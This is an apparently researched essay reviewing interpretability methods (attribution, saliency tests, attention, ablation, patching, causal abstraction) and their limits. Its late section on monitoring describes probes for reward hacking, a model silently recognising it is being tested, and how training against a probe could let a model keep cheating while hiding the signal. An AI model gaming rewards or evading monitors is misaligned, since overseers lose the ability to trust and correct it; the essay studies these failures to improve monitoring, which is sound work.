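All four results are correct. A gradient heat map would be blank, however, and a viewer could easily conclude that neither input matters.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed integrated gradients partly to solve this problem. The method starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input x, adding up the gradients on the way. The score for input i is

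(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the example, the path runs through the points (α, α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so each input scores ½.

Removing x₁ would not change the output of f, though a viewer might take this score to mean that the output would halve. It would halve for g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2, which has the same integrated gradients as f at (1, 1).

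The scores also depend on the baseline and the path. If the baseline is (1, 0), the output is already 1 and both inputs score 0. If the path from (0, 0) raises x₁ first and then x₂, x₁ gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, can also treat them alike but give different scores. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit, whereas Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

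The choice of baseline can greatly change the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a case in which switching from a zero baseline to an average baseline reversed the sign of most features' scores for the same model and input. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the classifier relies on a black patch, because the formula multiplies by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

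### Randomisation tests

Researchers worried early on that some heat maps might not depend on what the model had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the new heat maps with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. A method that describes what a model has learned should produce different maps in both tests.

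- **Passed:** Plain gradients did, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer.
- **Failed:** Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and neither did those of guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM.
- **Mixed:** With integrated gradients, and with the gradient multiplied by the input, the signs of the scores changed but their sizes stayed similar. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights.

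The results are mixed because both methods multiply gradients by the input, or by its difference from the baseline, so even random gradients leave a noisy copy of the picture. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some heat maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that these verdicts depend on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the correct heat map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. The two maps would then be similar because of the task, not because of a fault in the method.

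Researchers designed tasks for which a trained network's heat map should differ from a random one's. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's maps highlighted the relevant object.

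The reply shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a model has learned, although the evidence is mainly example maps. It doesn't show that the method is safe for ordinary photographs, where its maps for a trained network and one with random weights may look the same. The practical lesson is to run the test on the task at hand. In the lecture notes *Saliency Maps*, Sankaran (2026) ran it on integrated gradients, using a photograph of a cockatoo. The bird disappeared from the map as soon as the top block of layers had random weights, but the rank correlation between the sizes of the old and new scores was still about 0.5.

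### What the scores cannot guarantee

The functions f and g have the same integrated gradients but respond differently to the removal of x₁. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that similar pairs exist for every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** The scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over the baseline.
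- **Linearity:** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular way of calculating Shapley values, have both properties.

The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes by up to a distance δ, for example whether the output rises or falls. Specificity is the lowest probability of recognising a rise across all models in which the output rises, and sensitivity is the corresponding probability for a fall. For any rule based on the scores, the two add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. A positive score therefore does not guarantee that raising the feature raises the output, nor does a score of zero guarantee that the feature has no effect.

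Two conditions must hold. Part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question, and the possible models must be flexible enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks normally meet the second condition. For linear models, which do not meet it, the scores do reveal the effect of a change.

The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature, where completeness fixes the score as f(x) minus the baseline average. The slope near x therefore doesn't affect the score. Someone can choose any behaviour near x and bend the function farther from x until the score reaches any value they want. The table shows three functions with x = 1 and a baseline of 0.

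| Function | Score, f(1) − f(0) | Effect of raising x slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | Output rises |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | No change |
| 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | Output falls |

With many features, one can use a model that depends on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to this case. The plain gradient distinguishes the three functions because its values are 1, 0 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes.

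This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better than the ones in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether the output would be higher after increasing a feature or after decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image experiments tested individual pixels, so they do not show whether heat maps can locate an important region.

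Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on changed inputs. For f, four runs are enough to answer every question about removing inputs. Guarantees for larger problems take many more runs. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 runs to find out with at least 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to small changes in ten features.

### Rankings of correlated features

Another impossibility result concerns rankings of features across retrained models rather than individual heat maps. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of correlated features cannot have all of these properties:

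- **Faithful:** It places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
- **Stable:** It is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** It decides every pair of features, with no ties. (Completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense is unrelated.)

The proof assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. Networks A and B from the earlier example are such a pair, since x₁ and x₂ were always equal but A used only x₁ and B only x₂. A complete ranking must rank one of the two inputs higher, say x₁. If the ranking is stable, it also ranks x₁ higher for network B, which is unfaithful because B uses only x₂.

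The result matters only where its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues derive the assumption for features that are interchangeable in the data, provided the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Correlation alone is not enough, because one of two correlated features may predict the outcome so much better that every model ranks it first. Still, they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

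As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of 25 or more models and reporting ties. This makes sense for someone who wants to know which features are generally useful, but a rejected loan applicant is affected by one model, and the average may not describe it.

### Attention maps

An attention map colours each word according to a weight that the model already computes when it processes the text. An attention mechanism gives each position in the text a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how early studies treated the weights as direct explanations of a model's decisions.

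Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged this practice. Most of their experiments used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, in this case in both directions, before applying attention. They ran three tests:

- **Agreement with other measures:** They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For film reviews, the average rank correlations were about 0.37 and 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order. In a simpler model that did not mix information between words, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65.
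- **Shuffling:** They randomly reassigned the weights to different words. The prediction often hardly changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention.
- **Searching for alternatives:** They looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

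"Attention is not Explanation" suggests that the recurrent network may be why moving attention to other words usually had little effect on the prediction. By the time attention is applied, the vector at "was" may already contain information about "waste", so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone. The exceptions included hospital records in which a few words clearly indicated diabetes, where moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

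In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the other two tests. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the weights from the part of the model that computes them and then altered them separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one.

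They therefore trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. This worked, although the weights could not differ as much as those in Jain and Wallace's search. They also found that some tasks barely needed attention. On two sets of news texts, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01. Shuffling the weights on such tasks reveals little about attention in models that depend on it.

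In a further test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that processed each word without its context. The table shows the simple model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
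| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful, or practically tied for most useful, on every task, so they are not arbitrary. They pick out words that help predict the label. But this relation between words and labels does not show that the original model's predictions depended on those particular weights. The imitating models are evidence that the predictions need not depend on them, since a model with clearly different weights could predict the sentiment of full reviews just as well.

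Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which correctly describes how the model reached its prediction. Jain and Wallace's warning was about faithful explanations, and it still largely holds after Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply.

The question remains open for current language models, which have many attention heads across many layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls it contested and notes that the original studies mostly examined classifiers. Its experiments redirect 16–24% of the attention in language models and test whether the models' behaviour changes as predicted.

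Other researchers combine attention with a second source of evidence. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a method that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient if the gradient is positive, so a large weight scores zero if small changes to it don't affect the output. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention as a partial explanation of which laws a model predicts are relevant to a court case, and checks it by deleting the sentences with the highest weights. An attention map is a reasonable way to choose which sentences to delete, but the evidence that they matter comes from testing whether deleting them changes the output.

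### A hospital tag on chest radiographs

Heat maps can be very useful when they highlight something that should be irrelevant. Sankaran cites a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who trained networks to distinguish chest radiographs of COVID-19 patients from those of healthy people. A heat map highlighted a hospital's tag in the top right corner of an image. Some hospitals had contributed a larger share of the COVID-19 images than others, so the tag helped to predict the diagnosis even though it has no effect on health.

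The map gave good reason to suspect that the network relied on the tag, because no sign of the disease could be in that corner. It did not prove this, because printed letters have sharp edges, and some heat-map methods highlight edges regardless of what the network has learned.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested their networks on radiographs from other hospitals, and the networks performed worse. This would be expected if the networks had learned to recognise hospitals instead of the disease. But the drop in performance alone does not show that the tag was the cause, because hospitals also differ in their equipment and patients.

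A more specific test is to swap the tags between a COVID-19 image and a healthy one, leave everything else unchanged, and run the network again. Swapping patches of the same size from elsewhere in the images provides a control. If swapping the tags changes the predictions much more than swapping the patches does, the network relies on the tags.

The model may also use the lungs, even if they are blank on the heat map. If the tag alone pushes the output to its limit, the gradient for the lungs can be zero, as it was for both inputs at (1, 1). Researchers would have to remove the tag and then alter the lungs to find out.

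## What interventions add and when an association is enough

The heat map of the chest radiographs suggested that the network relied on a hospital's tag, and swapping the tags would test this. Researchers can similarly test whether a pattern inside a model affects the output by changing the visualised activations and observing what happens. These experiments can support causal claims about the model, but the results depend heavily on the experimental design.

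### Four choices in every experiment

Suppose GPT-2 Small has to complete the sentence "Mary and John met for lunch, and John handed a menu to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Suppose also that a flattened map of the activations at some layer separates prompts by which of the two names comes first. To find out whether the model uses this information, a researcher has to choose four things:

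- **The variable:** the activations to change, which could be a whole layer, one attention head or a single direction.
- **The replacement value:** zero, an average, or the value from another prompt.
- **The outcome measure:** for instance, how often the predicted name changes, or how far apart the two names' scores are.
- **The comparison:** the effect of a similar change elsewhere, such as along a random direction.

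A hypothetical example shows how much the replacement value matters. Suppose a unit's activation h is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. The next layer computes (h − 5)², so the output is always 1.

| Replacement for h | Output |
|---|---|
| Zero | 25 |
| The average, 5 | 0 |
| The value from another input, 4 or 6 | 1 |

Replacing h with zero or its average suggests that the unit is very important, while replacing it with values from other inputs suggests that it has no effect. The two results differ because the next layer needs h to be 4 or 6 but responds the same way to both, so the information in h never affects the output. The large effects come from values that h never has in a normal run. Values from other inputs can cause a similar problem when several units normally vary together, because changing only one of them creates a combination that no input produces.

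The outcome measure can matter just as much. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) patched one direction in GPT-2 Small, which reduced the gap between the two names' scores by 47% on average but changed the predicted name in only 4% of cases. The gap is normally about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 (e^3.5) times as probable as the wrong one. A 47% reduction still leaves it more than six times as probable. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the gap because several parts of a model often contribute to one decision, and three parts with effects of this size would together be enough to change the answer.

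### Testing necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a part is necessary for a behaviour by checking whether the behaviour continues without it. Patching can test whether the part's value is sufficient, by copying that value from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores one component's activations and inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", those activations were enough to change the answer, given everything else in the second run.

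The two tests can disagree. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, are both 1 in a run where the behaviour occurs (an output of 1) and both 0 in a run where it doesn't.

| The network outputs 1 if | Ablation: h₁ := 0 in the run with the behaviour | Patching: h₁ := 1 in the run without it |
|---|---|---|
| both activations are 1 | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |
| either activation is 1 | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |

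A researcher who used only ablation would miss h₁ in the "either" network, where it is sufficient but not necessary. Using only patching would miss it in the "both" network, where it is necessary but not sufficient.

### Backup pathways

The "either" network is a simple case of overdetermination, in which an outcome has several causes, each enough by itself. Both activations in that network are always at work, but a network can also have a backup that becomes active only when something else fails. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by McGrath and colleagues on this "hydra effect" in language models, where an ablation may leave the behaviour unchanged because other pathways compensate.

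For example, suppose a network copies its input x into h, and a backup unit b equals x if h is 0, and 0 otherwise. The output is h + b. For an input of 3, h is 3 and b is 0, so the output is 3. If a researcher sets h to 0, b becomes 3 and the output doesn't change. The ablation therefore suggests that h does nothing, although h produced the whole output in the normal run.

Two other experiments reveal h's role. Patching in h = 5 from another input leaves b at 0 and changes the output to 5. Setting h to 0 while holding b at its normal value of 0 reduces the output to 0. The simple ablation correctly measured the total effect of removing h, including the backup's response, but not what h contributes when the model runs normally.

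### Patches that open a dormant route

A patch can also change the output through a route the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that computes three activations from its input, h = (x, 0, x), and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x and comes entirely from h₃, because h₁ has no connection to the output and h₂ is always 0.

The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 3. Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the activation vector that lies in that direction.

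| Patched | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Patching along the halfway direction works as well as patching h₃, even though neither h₁ nor h₂ carries the signal. The two runs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs. The patch splits that difference equally between h₁ and h₂, which raises h₂ to 1, a value it never has in a normal run. Since h₂ is connected to the output, the output changes.

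Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues had indicated that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal about the order of the two names, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to select the right name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but did not seem to contribute much. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used gradients to search this block for the direction that, when patched, would best make the model behave as if the names were in the opposite order. They ran the same search on the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs.

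| Patched | Reduction in the score gap | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it that cannot | 0% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole block also replaces the value along the direction found there. If the model normally sent information about the names' order along that direction, the larger patch should have reduced the gap too, but the gap increased slightly. The next two rows show why. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in the block's activations have no effect on its output, and the direction lies partly in them. Removing that part of the direction eliminates most of the patch's effect, just as patching h₂ alone has no effect in the small network.

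Rotating the small network's axes can make the halfway direction look like the genuine one, so the network can be redescribed as containing two signals that normally cancel out. It is harder to argue that the block in GPT-2 contains two such signals about the order of the names, because the rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Makelov and colleagues also expect to find directions like the halfway one in almost every MLP block that lies between two communicating parts of a model, and it seems unlikely that all of these blocks contain signals that cancel perfectly.

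This criticism does not apply to every patch. Further experiments gave evidence that the direction in the residual stream is part of the model's normal computation. A good check is to remove the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and patch again. If the effect remains, a dormant route is much less likely to explain it.

The same problem affects attempts to edit facts in a model. Other researchers had noticed that changing a layer's weights can change a fact even when the fact does not seem to be stored there. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant route, so its success is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

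### Many circuits for one network

Researchers often judge a proposed circuit by removing everything outside it. They call the circuit faithful if the output stays the same, and minimal if no smaller part of it is also faithful. Many circuits can pass both tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an earlier study in which Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched small networks and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, including in random networks.

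Redundancy can produce many circuits for the same behaviour. Suppose a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into ten units and outputs 1 if at least five of them are 1. Any five units form a faithful circuit if removing the others means setting them to 0. The circuit is also minimal, since four units cannot reach the threshold. The network therefore has 252 such circuits, one for each way to choose five units from ten. Some of these circuits share no units, such as units 1–5 and units 6–10.

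More varied interventions can resolve this. When the input is 1 and a researcher sets units 1–5 to 0, the network still outputs 1. If units 1–5 alone produced the output, it would have been 0. The same experiment on units 6–10 shows that they don't produce the output alone either, and together the two experiments rule out all 252 circuits as complete explanations. The correct explanation is the threshold rule, which no single five-unit circuit expresses.

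Méloux and colleagues distinguish overdetermination from underspecification, in which many predictive models fit the same observations. Underspecification mainly affects probes, heat maps and sparse autoencoders, and they recommend reducing it by limiting which explanations researchers may consider. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation and patching, and the main remedy is to ask more varied questions through more targeted interventions. Preferring simple explanations often fails to single one out, because competing circuits can be equally simple.

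### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement a whole algorithm, such as "find the repeated name, then choose the other one". It requires a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

An alignment map converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers and assigns some of them to the algorithm's variables. The researcher replaces the assigned numbers with their values from another input, converts the list back into activations and lets the network finish. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's answer then matches the algorithm's.

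Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them to. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
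2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, there are some activations that would make the network produce each possible output.
4. The network's units can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers replacement values that some input could produce, possibly after other interventions of the same kind. Researchers usually use such values in these tests.

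The argument relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input leaves distinct activations, a complicated enough map can work as a lookup table that matches each input's activations to the variable's correct value. After the researcher changes that value, the map can produce activations from which the rest of the network computes the required answer. The match is then perfect, but it is better evidence about the map than about the network.

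Sutter and colleagues also tested flexible maps on language models of up to 410 million weights, using the task with two names. They could match an algorithm for the task almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but their most complex map gave a near-perfect match at every stage they tested. A linear map came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's.

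Causal abstraction can still be useful despite this theorem, which establishes that a suitable map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that were not in the maps' training data, accuracy was low. The proof also fails if researchers may use only linear maps, but that restriction assumes something about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify their intuition in favour of it. Researchers who use probes must also choose how much to restrict them, since a powerful probe may learn the labels for itself.

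### Predicting behaviour from attention patterns

Causal experiments can go wrong in several ways, but the best argument for using associations is that they sometimes answer the question directly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) wanted to use a model's internal activity on familiar inputs to predict how it would treat new kinds of input. They trained many small transformers on a task with two possible rules.

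The task was to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires correct nesting, so that no closing bracket comes before its partner. Every string in the training data satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could classify them all correctly using either rule. The new strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, which made them valid under the first rule and invalid under the second.

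Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the training settings and the random seeds. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. On the new strings, most followed one of the two rules, but a few one-layer models used only the first bracket.

The researchers then looked for attention heads that tracked incorrect nesting. They called a position a violation if the string up to that point contained more closing than opening brackets, as at the third bracket of "())(". They classed a head as hierarchical if its attention from the end of the string separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

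Models with at least one hierarchical head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. This held among two-layer models and among three-layer models, so depth alone does not explain it. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule.

A second experiment used 79 models that turned English statements into questions. A model given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, which were always the same word in the training data. Models with a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences tended to move that word in new sentences too, where the two rules gave different answers.

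### What the ablations added

Li and colleagues next tested whether the attention patterns caused the behaviour they predicted. In the bracket models, they replaced each head's attention with equal attention to all earlier positions. The effect depended on the type of head:

- **Violation-detecting heads** always gave more attention to violations. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less well after the ablation, as one would expect if the heads helped to implement it.
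- **Sign-matching heads** gave more attention to violations only if the whole string had too many closing brackets, and otherwise to the other positions. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule better after the ablation.

The sign-matching heads therefore predicted the nesting rule while interfering with it. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only this type. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be side effects of learning the rule, or may malfunction on new data. Removing one head at a time gave the same general result. In the models that formed questions, ablating the predictive heads barely changed behaviour on new sentences.

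The effects of ablations on familiar data were also a poor guide to their effects on new data. In the bracket models, ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. The models may have had backup pathways that worked on familiar strings but failed on new ones.

The ablations correctly measured what happened when the researchers changed the attention. But a pattern can predict a rule without helping to carry it out. If the same course of training tends to produce both the nesting rule and a certain head, the head is useful for predicting the rule whatever the head does. This prediction is a question of association in Pearl's hierarchy, so observations are the right kind of evidence for it.

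Li and colleagues knew how attention and behaviour were related because they had trained hundreds of similar models and could check each one's rule, but nobody has hundreds of comparable copies of a leading chatbot. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approach would be hard to extend to large models, where individual heads matter less, and to tasks without clearly defined rules. Even in their small models, a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on new strings.

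### Monitoring and the search for hypotheses

Associations are also useful for monitoring. Suppose a probe flags 90% of the runs in which a model cheats on a task and 1% of the rest. If the model cheats in 200 of 10,000 runs, the probe flags 180 of these and 98 others, so about 65% of flagged runs involve cheating. The calculation is the same whether the activation the probe reads causes the cheating, results from it or shares a cause with it.

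Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes monitors of this kind. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task. The company reports that, as a model works, its probes can detect an internal signal that "accompanies" reward hacking. That wording is appropriately modest. Shone and Dunlap tested individual neurons as detectors of harmful text, which also didn't require showing that the neurons caused anything. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

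Associations are also enough for finding hypotheses, because later experiments can rule out the wrong ones. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, one to describe a target model's activations in words and the other to rebuild the activations from the description. Good reconstruction does not guarantee that a description is true. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. The researchers then checked their findings with other methods, such as varying the prompts.

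Interpretability teams at large companies have moved towards practical uses like these. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

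Causal questions still matter after this change. Lindsey also lists investigations into why models behaved badly, which often require finding out what in the situation led to a decision. A monitor can flag a bad action without explaining it, but an investigator who wants to prevent similar actions needs to know what caused it.

### When a change in the data breaks an association

A monitor can become unreliable even if the model's internal workings stay the same. If the model in the example above cheats in only 10 of 10,000 runs, the probe flags about 9 of them, along with about 100 runs that don't involve cheating. The share of flagged runs that involve cheating falls from 65% to about 8%, although the probe's sensitivity hasn't changed.

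A change in the confounders can reduce predictive accuracy more. In the earlier example, network A's unused activation h₂ predicted the output with 90% accuracy because the two inputs agreed in 90% of cases. If they agree in only half of the cases in new data, h₂ predicts the output no better than chance, while h₁, which produces the output, still predicts it perfectly. Li and colleagues cite supporting work by Huang and colleagues, who found that features with a causal role in the model predicted its errors under simulated data shifts better than features without one.

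Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor unreliable. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a probe, and the probe's signal is only a side effect of cheating, the model could lose the signal and keep cheating. The association came from runs in which nobody was trying to change the signal, so it may not hold once training changes it. Some risk would remain even if the signal helped cause the cheating, because the model might learn another way to cheat.

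These are good reasons to keep testing monitors on new data and after further training. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### Reporting a result so that others can judge it

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reporting steps for both observational and causal findings. Researchers should first state the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. An explanation's total error is its average error over those questions. Interchange-intervention accuracy fits this scheme, because it equals one minus the average error on questions about swapped values.

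Researchers should state which question an explanation is meant to answer, so that a narrow success does not look like a general one. They should also report how large the remaining error is and whether other explanations do equally well. If they tested the ten-unit network only by removing units outside a circuit, they should report that any five of the ten units work equally well, rather than naming units 1–5. Asking fewer questions cannot rule out any of these explanations, because an explanation that answers every question perfectly also answers any subset of them perfectly.

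Researchers can then quantify uncertainty by repeating the analysis with different random seeds, prompts and replacement values, and reporting how much the result changes. They can often reuse stored activations, so this need not take much extra computation.

Finally, researchers should test the finding against stated alternatives. These can include networks with completely random weights, networks with one layer reset, partly trained versions of the model, shuffled labels or a random rotation of the activations. Twenty such controls are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Méloux and colleagues do not ask for all this in exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses.

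For the direction in GPT-2's MLP block, the declared question would be how much the gap between the two names' scores changes when the value along that direction is replaced with its value from a prompt with the names in the opposite order. Repeating the search with other seeds and prompts would show how stable the 46.7% reduction is. The alternatives to test would be that random directions have a similar effect, or that the patch acts through a dormant route. Patching only the part of the direction that can affect the output, which tests for a dormant route, reduced the effect to 13.5%. The patch can still influence the model's answer, but it is not good evidence that GPT-2 normally uses that direction to keep track of the names.
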